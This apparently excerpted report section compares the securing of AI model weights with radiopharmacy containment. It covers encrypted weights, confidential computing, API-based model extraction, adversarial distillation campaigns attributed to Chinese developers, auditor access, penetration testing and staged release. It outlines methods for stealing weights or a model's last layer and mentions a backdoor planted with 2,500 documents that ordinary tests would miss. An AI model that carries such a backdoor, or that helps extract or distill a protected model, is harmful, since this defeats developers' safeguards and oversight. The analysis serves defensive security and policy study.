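Reading the watermark also requires access to the stolen weights, which may be impossible to get if the thief runs the model privately. At best, a watermark shows where the weights came from, as a label does for a syringe. That might support a lawsuit or help the developer close the leak, but it does not recover the stolen copy.

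### Keys that expire

The closest substitute for radioactive decay is an encryption key with a time limit. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and gives each machine a key that expires after, say, a day. A machine that does not renew its key can no longer open the file. The developer can choose the time limit, whereas a half-life is fixed, and can end access early by refusing renewal if it suspects a theft.

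*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how to safely lend a machine the key that decrypts model weights. A key service stores this weights key. A machine that needs it creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the service the public key with proof of what software the machine is running. The service checks the proof, encrypts the weights key with the public key, and sends it back. Only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, so someone who records the exchange learns nothing useful.

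For the riskiest models, the guide suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. A thief with access to the network at any other time would be unable to request the key. This is easier with a few machines than with thousands, since some machine in a large fleet is always restarting and needs the key.

Unlike radioactive decay, expiry can be prevented. Once a machine has decrypted the weights, the time limit works only if the machine erases them when time runs out. An intruder who controls the machine can prevent the erasure or copy the weights first, and the unencrypted copy will not expire.

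A stolen file is safer if it is still encrypted, but not necessarily forever. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of thieves who store encrypted weights in the hope that the key will leak or someone will break the cipher. A file stolen last month can still be opened with last month's key, so a developer who changes the key each month also has to destroy the old ones.

People can also change the rules that control access to the weights, whereas they can't change the half-life of technetium. If an intruder takes over an administrator's account at a cloud provider, a small edit to the access policy may be enough to make the key service decrypt the weights for anyone the intruder names.

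### Hardware that opens the file only in approved places

Lending a key makes sense only if the borrowing machine can be trusted. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected processor, and even the computer's operating system cannot read the protected memory. The processor can prove what code it is running by providing a measurement of the software, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If someone has altered the software, the measurement changes and the key service refuses to lend the key.

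Together, these steps make the weights usable only on approved machines, so a thief who copies the encrypted file to another data centre cannot run the model. The weights are then rather like a medicine that exists only inside its hot cell, except that the barrier has to hold while the processor is working on the unencrypted weights. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too slow for large models.

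The arrangement also starts late, because developers normally encrypt a model for use only after training it. By then, unencrypted copies exist on the developer's own storage. The developer could destroy those copies afterwards, but a forgotten backup would leave the weights exposed. Alternatively, it could train the model inside protected hardware from the beginning.

Old software is another weakness. If the developer replaces an approved program because of a flaw but the key service still accepts the old version, a thief can run that version, present a valid proof and exploit the flaw to obtain the weights. The developer must therefore withdraw approval from every program it retires.

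The largest gap is protection against physical attack, which commercial chip-makers do not promise. An attacker could tap the wiring between chips, read memory chips just after cutting their power, or open a chip to reach the cores, where the weights must be unencrypted during computation. A data-centre technician working for a foreign state might be able to try any of these. The SL5 draft calls for encrypted links between chips, and for tamper protection that covers the cores and could erase the data when it detects an intrusion.

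The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims more modestly to make attacks on a running system uneconomic, according to a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. The attacker in the SL5 draft has up to $1 billion and may be able to afford an attack that would be uneconomic for a criminal. RAND therefore asks for protection against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5, and wants the key to the weights to be created and kept inside the protected hardware.

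Approved hardware can still be in the wrong place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses chips that prove their location by replying to servers around the world, which time the response. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. This is one of the few ways physics helps protect a file. But the timing only locates the device that holds the chip's secret key, so if someone extracts the key, a device in the approved building can answer for a chip on another continent.

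The same work describes an enclosure that would destroy a chip if it detected tampering, and estimates that one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. It also expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. For now, confidential computing should protect well against remote intruders and dishonest cloud staff with ordinary access, but less well against anyone who can work on the machine undisturbed. This is a reason to use it in addition to physical security.

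### The internet's root key

Engineers already guard one digital secret, the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), with something like a pharmacy's combination of barriers and procedure. DNS turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to this single key. Someone who stole it could help forge addresses for much of the internet.

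The key is kept inside hardware security modules, sealed devices that can use a key without revealing it. According to *Signing the root in public* (2025), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, a module can destroy the key if it detects tampering. Staff never connect the modules to a network and turn them on only under strict procedures. As with a hot cell, the operator puts material in and gets a product out without ever touching what is inside.

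ICANN, the non-profit organisation responsible for the root, keeps the modules at two sites, in Virginia and California. Slides by Filip for a Czech and Slovak network operators' group describe four signing ceremonies a year, alternating between the sites. At least three officers from a pool of outside volunteers attend each ceremony, and cameras record everything. The ceremony room leads to a room of safes, some of which contain deposit boxes. According to Verisign, which handles the root's routine signing, participants follow a written script, with witnesses' initials and the times beside the steps. The laptop they use starts from a read-only disc.

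Staff could still reach the key despite these precautions. ICANN needs access in an emergency, so it keeps the modules in the same building as the smart cards that activate them. The Internet Society (2015) explained that staff could drill open the deposit boxes and tear the cards out of their bags. However, the bags show any tampering, and the volunteers inspect them at the next ceremony. This partly makes up for the fact that a file can be stolen without anything going missing. An intact bag is good evidence that nobody used the card inside, although a torn one does not prove that anyone used the key. Couriers carrying encrypted weights between enclaves could use the same kind of bag.

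The root key also has a limited life, although retiring it is slow. IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, records in *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* that the current key first appeared in the DNS on 11 January 2025. It took over on 11 October 2026, and the old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) predicted that most people would notice nothing, but that AI-written code with its own DNS settings might have trouble. ICANN then announced that the change had gone to plan and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. So even with 21 months' warning, replacing a key can inconvenience legitimate users. A developer whose keys expire every day would need renewal to work nearly perfectly.

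The root key is far smaller than a model's weights. It is built on a 2,048-bit number, or 256 bytes, which would pass through a cap of 1,500 bytes per second in under a fifth of a second. The key's guardians can rely only on nobody ever extracting it, whereas a developer can also rely on the size of the weights, which would take much longer to pass through the same cap.

The key, by contrast, rarely has to be used. It signs a set of working keys, which are used for everyday signing, so four ceremonies a year are enough. Weights are harder to keep out of everyday use, because a model needs them for every token it writes. One approach is to have a weaker model write the replies with a few bits of help from a stronger one, but the weaker model's answers are worse, whereas a signature from a working key is as good as any other.

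A ceremony would suit the key that unlocks the weights much better than the weights themselves. The key is small, and a developer with a stable set of machines might need it only when loading a new model or opening a courier's drive, so witnesses could watch each use. But the machines would hold the decrypted weights for weeks after the witnesses left, and during that time the developer would rely on the cap, the verifier and the chip.

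## Can access to a model be dispensed in single doses?

Most of a model's customers need only its answers, which the developer can provide one at a time without releasing the weights. Radiopharmacy staff similarly draw doses for several patients from one vial.

### Drawing a dose for eleven o'clock

A pharmacist works backwards from the appointment, because the dose weakens on its way to the patient. If the patient needs an activity $A$ at the injection, which is $t$ hours away, the syringe must now hold

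$$A_{\text{now}} = A \times 2^{t/T}$$

where $T$ is the half-life. Dividing by the vial's concentration gives the volume to draw. Suppose a vial holds 500 megabecquerels of technetium-99m per millilitre at 08:00, and two patients need 700 megabecquerels each. The patient booked for 11:00 needs 990 megabecquerels at 08:00, or about 2 millilitres. The patient booked for 14:00 needs 1,400, or 2.8 millilitres. The pharmacist still measures each syringe, because the right volume from a weak vial makes a weak dose.

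USP requires the syringe's label to carry a radiation warning and details of the isotope and its activity. The label on the shield around the syringe must also give the volume, the expiry time and the route of injection. These minimum rules require the patient's name only for treatments and blood products.

The time limit for using a dose starts when a needle first pierces the vial or a sterile tip is exposed to room air. A dose drawn in a clean-air cabinet can be used for up to 12 hours if the cabinet stands in an ordinary room with a marked boundary, 24 hours in a class 8 buffer room, and 96 hours in a class 7 one. These limits are based on the risk of microbial contamination, and technetium usually decays too much to be useful before they are reached. After 96 hours, or 16 half-lives, one part in 65,536 remains.

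Decay can also spoil a dose of the albumin particles used in lung scans. The particles remain as their technetium decays, so an older preparation needs more of them to deliver the same radioactivity. In USP's example, a dose that contains 200,000 particles at its calibration time would need 700,000 about 11 hours later.

American rules for immediate use let clinics prepare a dose outside a clean-air cabinet if they use it quickly and for only one patient. A clinician must inject the dose within one hour of the first puncture or exposure. Staff must discard everything they opened when the hour ends or the patient has had the dose, whichever comes first. They may pool two or more syringes for one patient but must discard whatever is left. They may split a dose between patients only in a clean-air cabinet. Staff need not have passed a media fill, which tests sterile technique, but microbes have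 little time to multiply in an hour, and a mistake affects only one patient.

### What an interface controls

Developers sell access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which connects a customer's own software to the model. Four controls govern most of this traffic:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ties requests to a customer whom the developer can bill or shut out | One customer can open many accounts |
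| Identity check | Ties the account to a person or company | An approved customer can resell access |
| Quota | Caps how much an account can use in a given time | Many small accounts add up |
| Log | Records requests and answers for later investigation | The answers have already left |

Identity checks matter most when a developer refuses to serve some customers. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Logs help identify users afterwards. In one case, Anthropic used the data attached to requests to trace accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

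A pharmacy's records look similar, but a doctor has decided that the patient needs the dose. With a model, no one fills the doctor's role. The customer chooses what to ask and how often, and the developer has to infer the purpose from the requests.

The larger difference is that a customer can keep an answer forever, copy it, and combine it with answers from thousands of other accounts, while decay and the patient's body use up technetium after a clinician injects it. Pooling technetium doses yields only a bigger dose, not a generator, but a developer with enough answers can train a model that writes its own.

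### Working out the weights from the answers

Researchers studying this problem initially tried to recover the weights themselves. Some simple models give them away completely. A logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p$ of a yes-or-no outcome from $d$ inputs, follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

A binary logistic regression model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknown numbers, and each exact probability it returns supplies one equation. A customer who sends $d+1$ suitable queries can therefore solve for the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method against commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

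A large language model is too complicated to solve this way, but its last step is simple. The model multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix to score every token it might write next. However many score lists an outsider collects, at most $h$ can be linearly independent, so counting the independent ones reveals $h$. The same lists reveal the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They found that $h$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

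The attack recovers only the last layer. In a trillion-weight model with a 100,000-token vocabulary and $h$ equal to 10,000, that layer would hold a billion weights, or a thousandth of the total. The attack also requires detailed scores, which a developer can withhold. Since then, the main concern has shifted to copying what a model can do, which requires only ordinary text.

### Training a rival on the answers

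In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. Developers routinely use the technique to make small, cheap versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation.

The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to write similar answers. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts so that training rewards the better ones. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

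In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

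Quotas are a weak defence when requests are spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) describes a later case from Anthropic's September threat report, which says Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is between five and six requests per account per day, which looks even more ordinary. Moonshot allegedly showed Claude's answers to its customers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

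The accounts often belong to resellers whose services, known in the Chinese market as transfer stations, relay requests and hide where they came from. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, the customers include professors, students and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than official prices. Some resellers also sell logs of their customers' requests and the answers to model makers, so customers may be supplying training data without knowing it.

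### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It accuses the companies of extracting billions of tokens, across millions of exchanges, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe pooled premium subscriptions and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

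The warning is more detailed than earlier American accusations, but it lists findings without showing the evidence. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025 and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

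Other accusations come mostly from the companies' American competitors. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had hidden their access behind third-party routers, according to Just Security. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic can see traffic that outsiders cannot, but both lose business to the companies they accuse. Both championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

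The accused companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Moonshot also declined to comment on Anthropic's September report. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations unfounded. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acts against Chinese companies.

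The September warning repeats a claim made in July, when a White House official said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a reply that month from Moonshot employee Randy Xia, who noted that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. The short gap is a good argument against the idea that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but it does not rule out some use of Fable's answers, because the last stages of training can take days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers also said at the time that the claim lacked evidence, and that some credited the model's own technical innovations.

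### How much ability do answers carry?

Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model, including abilities the developer has trained it not to use. Someone who distills the model doesn't get the weights, so they need their own chips and a student model, which can learn only from the original's outputs. If the original refuses every question about making a weapon, the student gets no worked examples on that subject. But it can still learn general skills in science or programming without learning to refuse. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

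Experiments on how much ability carries over have given very different results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The trained models impressed human raters because they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples barely covered.

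Distillation looks stronger when the student is also trained on the teacher's reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with its own R1 model to train smaller models from other developers. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and reward, without R1's examples, the model scored 47 per cent.

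Much smaller sets can help too. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent (from 8 to 15 of 30 problems). Two average accounts in Anthropic's February count could have collected that many examples.

These results do not show that a distiller can copy everything a frontier model does, because both student models had already learned a great deal from their original training and competition mathematics has answers that are easy to check. A count of tokens also cannot show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from an American one. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Distillation on this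 scale could not replace the first stage of training, though it could greatly improve the later stages.

A limit on outgoing data does not solve this problem for a public service, because those 16 billion tokens would take up about 64 gigabytes, a tiny part of what a service with a hundred million users sends out. Inside a weight enclave with a cap of 1,500 bytes per second, the same collection would take 16 months, but a thousand well-chosen examples could still get out in hours.

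### Watering down the dose

Developers try to keep most of the reasoning out of their models' answers because it makes good training material, but this can fail. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations, let researchers at the security company Xint move reasoning traces between models.

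Anthropic also runs software that looks for signs of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical prompts on one narrow skill or accounts that act in coordination. The company shares its findings with other developers and cloud providers, and has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar detection and sharing, including watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

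Their most contentious recommendation is to change the answers that suspected distillers receive. A developer could reduce the depth of the reasoning or vary the style without telling the customer. Secrecy is essential because a distiller who noticed would move to another account.

In a pharmacy, this would be like diluting a dose and leaving the label unchanged. A clinic relies on the label to know what is in the syringe, but this defence works only if customers cannot tell what they are getting. It will also affect honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 19,000 distillers and 99,800 honest customers, so about five in six of those given weakened answers would be honest.

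### Auditors who need more than answers

Some people have good reasons to ask for more than a normal customer gets. An auditor may want to know whether a model conceals an ability, or whether someone could train its safeguards away. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that answers alone cannot settle such questions. They also described a middle course, in which auditors run their own analyses on a model's internals without holding the file. Access can then come in grades:

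| What the auditor gets | What it allows | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Testing behaviour | Material for distillation |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how close the model came to a different answer | Possibly the last layer |
| Further training through the interface | Testing whether safeguards survive | A modified model that may misbehave |
| Internal activity, on the developer's machines | Looking for causes of behaviour | Far more data per question, and some know-how |
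| The file | Any test | The whole model |

The fourth grade is probably the most useful compromise, but the auditor cannot download the model's internal activity for analysis elsewhere. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers, generates two megabytes of internal activity per token, about 500,000 times the size of the token's text. Exporting that much at 1,500 bytes per second would take 22 minutes, so the auditor's software has to run next to the weights and send out only its findings, much as an auditor working in a SCIF would leave the file behind.

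Auditors also need to know that they are testing the same model the public uses. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about altered answers. That requires auditors to identify themselves, and a developer could then give them a better-behaved model. An anonymous auditor avoids this risk, but sending thousands of similar questions on one subject looks very much like distillation. A sensible audit might test the model both openly and anonymously and compare the results.

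### Who decides how much is enough?

Tight limits hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Many of the transfer stations' customers are students and academics, and stricter identity checks would shut some of them out along with the distillers. Small companies that run large batches of requests could lose quality without knowing why. Limits also let a few developers control who, including critics and competitors, may study or build on their models. According to 林, Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, acknowledged that the company uses distillation itself. He objected to unauthorised distillation partly because it lets competitors save development time and charge less. A developer could use safeguards that protect the public to protect its prices as well.

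Defenders of limits can reply that unrestricted access also harms people if it produces capable models without safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation can strip out guardrails. A developer could also vary the limits by leaving ordinary questions alone, checking bulk use more closely, and giving verified researchers higher quotas.

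This reply addresses the burden better than the concentration of control. In medicine, a doctor orders the dose and a regulator licenses the pharmacy, so the seller does not decide alone who gets what. But an AI developer usually sets the quota, judges the customer and hears any complaint. An outside body could decide which researchers qualify for deeper access, and customers could have the right to know when a developer has restricted them and to appeal.

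That right would conflict with the agencies' advice to weaken answers in secret. But secrecy may not protect a developer for long, because the agencies say distillers already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese developers at all. An open refusal would at least let an honest customer object, although a distiller could open another account.

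## How is containment tested, and who may authorise a release?

Before a developer gives anyone access to a model, someone has to judge whether the barriers around it work. Radiopharmacies test their own rooms and staff on a fixed schedule, against defined pass marks.

### Broth, smoke and gloves

USP requires a media fill to copy the operator's real work under the most stressful conditions they will meet, and recommends running it at the end of a work session. The operator draws up mock doses of nutrient broth. The containers are then incubated for seven days at 20 to 25 °C and seven at 30 to 35 °C, because different microbes grow best at different temperatures. If even one container turns cloudy, the operator fails and may not return to sterile work until they pass a re-evaluation.

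Clear broth could also mean that nothing can grow in it, so the supplier's certificate must show that each lot supports growth. Operators who start from non-sterile powder prepare an extra container that should turn cloudy. Staff must not disinfect their gloves just before pressing them onto growth plates, because the disinfectant could hide a failure.

| Test | How often | What counts as a failure |
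|---|---|---|
| Media fill | Before starting, then every 12 months | One cloudy container |
| Glove sampling | Three times before starting, then every 12 months | Any colony at first; later, more than three across both hands |
| Smoke study of the cabinet | Every 6 months | Air that does not sweep steadily away from the medicine |
| Filter leak test and particle count | Every 6 months | A leak, or a count above the room's class limit |
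| Pressure between rooms | Continuously | A step smaller than 0.02 inches of water |

Containment needs retesting after some equipment changes as well as on a schedule. *Guidance on validation and qualification of processes and operations involving radiopharmaceuticals* (Todde, Kolenc Peitl and colleagues, 2017) tells small radiopharmacies to list in advance the changes that require a new test, such as replacing an instrument. This would be difficult for a weight enclave used for research, because new code arrives all the time and each change could open a gap in containment. RAND's inference centre would be much easier to keep qualified because its software is fixed.

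### What two French hospitals found

*Implementation and validation of an in-house combined fluorescein/media-fill test* (Fersing, Deshayes and colleagues, 2021) describes rehearsals at a cancer hospital in Montpellier that used broth containing a dye that glows under ultraviolet light, so that one rehearsal could reveal both microbes and spills. Eleven operators, with about ten years' experience on average, each did three rehearsals on successive days. Each rehearsal produced 11 containers, and nothing grew in any of the 363. But the dye showed that eight operators had left drops on the shields around the vials, and that 35 of 198 mock patient syringes had liquid inside the cap. With a real medicine, the drops would be radioactive, and the patient might receive less than the measured dose because some was left in the cap.

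The researchers also ran three rehearsals with deliberate mistakes, in which the operator disinfected nothing and dabbed a finger on the vials' stoppers. All three rehearsals failed, but only 7 to 9 of the 11 containers turned cloudy each time. If a few containers can stay clear despite gross carelessness, the test could easily miss a single small slip. Another team had made its test harder by putting live microbes on the stoppers, but Fersing and colleagues decided against this because it would bring a biological hazard into the pharmacy.

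*Have you looked for “stranger things” in your automated PET dose dispensing system?* (Martin, Moyon and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a machine in Marseille that fills doses automatically. The researchers ran media fills and sampled surfaces every month for six months. The media fills all stayed clear, but the first surface samples from the area where the machine fills its cartridges contained bacteria typical of human hands. The researchers found the same bacteria on a cap that staff used every day to test the seal of the sterile filter, so this safety check was probably spreading the contamination. Staff added the cap to their cleaning routine, and later samples met the limits.

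Both studies show why a pharmacy needs several kinds of test. According to a guest column in Cell & Gene (2026), drug factories often report almost no microbes without showing that their sampling would have detected any that were present.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

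$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 trials, $p$ is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 3,000 would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The rule also helps explain an older allowance for large manufacturers. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, earlier European and American guidance set a target of no contaminated containers but called for an investigation, and possibly a repeat, if a run of more than 5,000 produced one. With one failure, the upper bound is about $4.7/n$, or 0.095 per cent for 5,000 containers, so one failure in 5,000 is about as reassuring as none in 3,000.

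A hospital never gets close to these numbers. The 363 clear containers in Montpellier would give an upper bound of 0.8 per cent if they were independent, but one person filled the 11 containers in each rehearsal in one sitting, so those containers are likely to succeed or fail together. Treating each of the 33 rehearsals as a single trial raises the bound to 8.7 per cent, and treating each of the 11 operators as a single trial raises it to 24 per cent.

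The bound also assumes that the test detects every fault. If it detects only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to about $3/(sn)$. If $s$ is 7 in 11, the lowest share of cloudy containers in the deliberately careless rehearsals, it would take about 4,700 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

### Attackers do not pick at random

All of this works because microbes arrive by chance. Suppose there are many routes through a barrier, that an accident takes route $i$ with probability $q_i$, and that the barrier fails on that route with probability $f_i$. Then

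$$P_{\text{accident}} = \sum_i q_i f_i \qquad\text{but}\qquad P_{\text{attack}} = \max_i f_i$$

since an attacker who has studied the barrier goes straight to the weakest route.

A network might have 10,000 routes in, one wide open and the rest perfectly secure. A tester who tries 3,000 routes at random, allowing repeats, has a 74 per cent chance of missing the open one. The tester could then correctly report that random attempts succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time, since the true figure is 0.01 per cent, but an attacker who finds the open route gets in every time.

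Attackers can also undo the benefit of stacking barriers. If two barriers each fail by accident one time in a thousand, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a million. But if one administrator manages both, a thief who steals the administrator's credentials may get through both. RAND asks for eight independent layers at SL5. A developer can establish that the layers are independent only by looking for what they share, because multiplying their failure rates assumes independence.

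Tests may also miss hidden faults. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents to plant a backdoor in their model. A tester who did not know the trigger could have sent the model a million ordinary prompts and recorded no failures.

USP's requirement to test under stressful conditions partly makes up for the lack of an attacker, since a tired operator at the end of a shift is a harder test than a fresh one. However, the operator is still trying to keep microbes out, so a test of protection for model weights needs someone who is trying to steal them.

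### What testers can establish about weights

In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Success proves that a route exists, which the owner can then close, but failure shows only that this team could not find one with the time, skill and access it had. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. The hypothetical attacker in the SL5 draft, with 1,000 experts working for years, would put in about 104,000 person-weeks in two years.

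Developers can narrow that gap by giving testers a head start, such as the building plans, the source code and an ordinary employee's account. This also lets them test the inner barriers, which an outside team might otherwise never reach. RAND's SL4 exercises, in which staff stage thefts, can use a dummy file of random numbers as large as the real model. The file is harmless if it is stolen, unlike the live microbes a pharmacist puts on stoppers, which are a real hazard.

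The developer can also test the testers. If it plants 20 flaws and the team finds 15, the team probably catches about three-quarters of flaws of that kind. Another method uses two teams that work separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake gives a total of 20 flaws, of which the teams have found 16, leaving four. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the very hard ones, and a state-backed attacker would be looking for the hard ones.

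An auditor checks whether the promised controls exist and whether staff follow them, for example by comparing the door log with the list of approved visitors. This can reveal a neglected procedure, but a procedure that staff follow may still be too weak to stop the attacker.

The auditor's competence matters too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair when the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor.

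Formal proof is the only one of these methods that covers every possible input. Engineers write a precise description of what a component may do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the component never does anything else. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system. The proof assumed that the processor worked as described, and it did not cover secrets leaking through timing. In 2018, other researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws that make ordinary processors leak secrets this way.

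Formal proof is best suited to small parts that rarely change, such as the device that enforces an egress limit. It can show that the device never exceeds the limit, if the hardware works as assumed, but it cannot rule out a technician carrying the weights out on a drive. Only adversarial testing of the whole site, including its staff, is likely to find that weakness.

### Shipping a medicine before its tests are finished

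Some radioactive medicines decay too quickly for anyone to finish testing them before use. Fluorine-18 has a half-life of about 110 minutes, while a standard sterility test takes 14 days. A batch that started at 10 gigabecquerels would probably contain no fluorine-18 atoms four days after production.

The European Commission's rules on making radiopharmaceuticals, Annex 3 of the EU's manufacturing guide, allow release in two stages. First, a designated person reviews the production records and any test results available. The manufacturer may then ship the medicine under quarantine, meaning the hospital can receive it but may not give it to a patient until satisfactory results arrive.

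In the second stage, the Qualified Person, an expert with overall responsibility for release, assesses the final results and certifies the batch. If some results, such as the sterility test, cannot be ready before the medicine is used, the Qualified Person certifies the batch conditionally and completes the certification later. A bad result may therefore arrive after the injection. The manufacturer needs a written procedure for that case, a way to trace each batch, and normally a sample kept for at least six months after the batch expires.

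Annex 3 generally does not cover hospitals that prepare doses from generators and kits. Manufacturers have only a narrow allowance to certify a medicine before showing that it meets every requirement. If the medicine has a long half-life, they should show this before anyone certifies it.

By that reasoning, a developer should finish its tests before releasing a model, because weights don't decay. Waiting does reduce the developer's lead, since rivals catch up. If a model's cost advantage halves every eight months, the rate implied by the estimate from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a 14-day wait removes about 4 per cent of it and a 30-day wait about 8 per cent. By comparison, a batch of fluorine-18 loses more than 8 per cent of its activity in a quarter of an hour.

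A developer could also use a quarantine, sending encrypted weights to a cloud company while testing continues and handing over the key only when somebody has approved the results. This would work better than it does in medicine, because a hospital could inject a quarantined dose by mistake, whereas the cloud company could not run the model without the key.

### Four steps with different ways back

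| Step | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before deployment | The developer | The whole plan, since the model is still in house |
| Staged access | The developer | Future access, though users keep the answers they have |
| Transfer to a cloud partner | The developer and the partner | Access to the key, if no decrypted copy has escaped |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing, because nobody can recall the copies |

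Faults are easiest to deal with when evaluation finds them before deployment. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a voluntary scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, under which companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) observed that somebody has to sign off on such a submission and that the work "has no job title yet". An EU medicines manufacturer would give this work to the Qualified Person.

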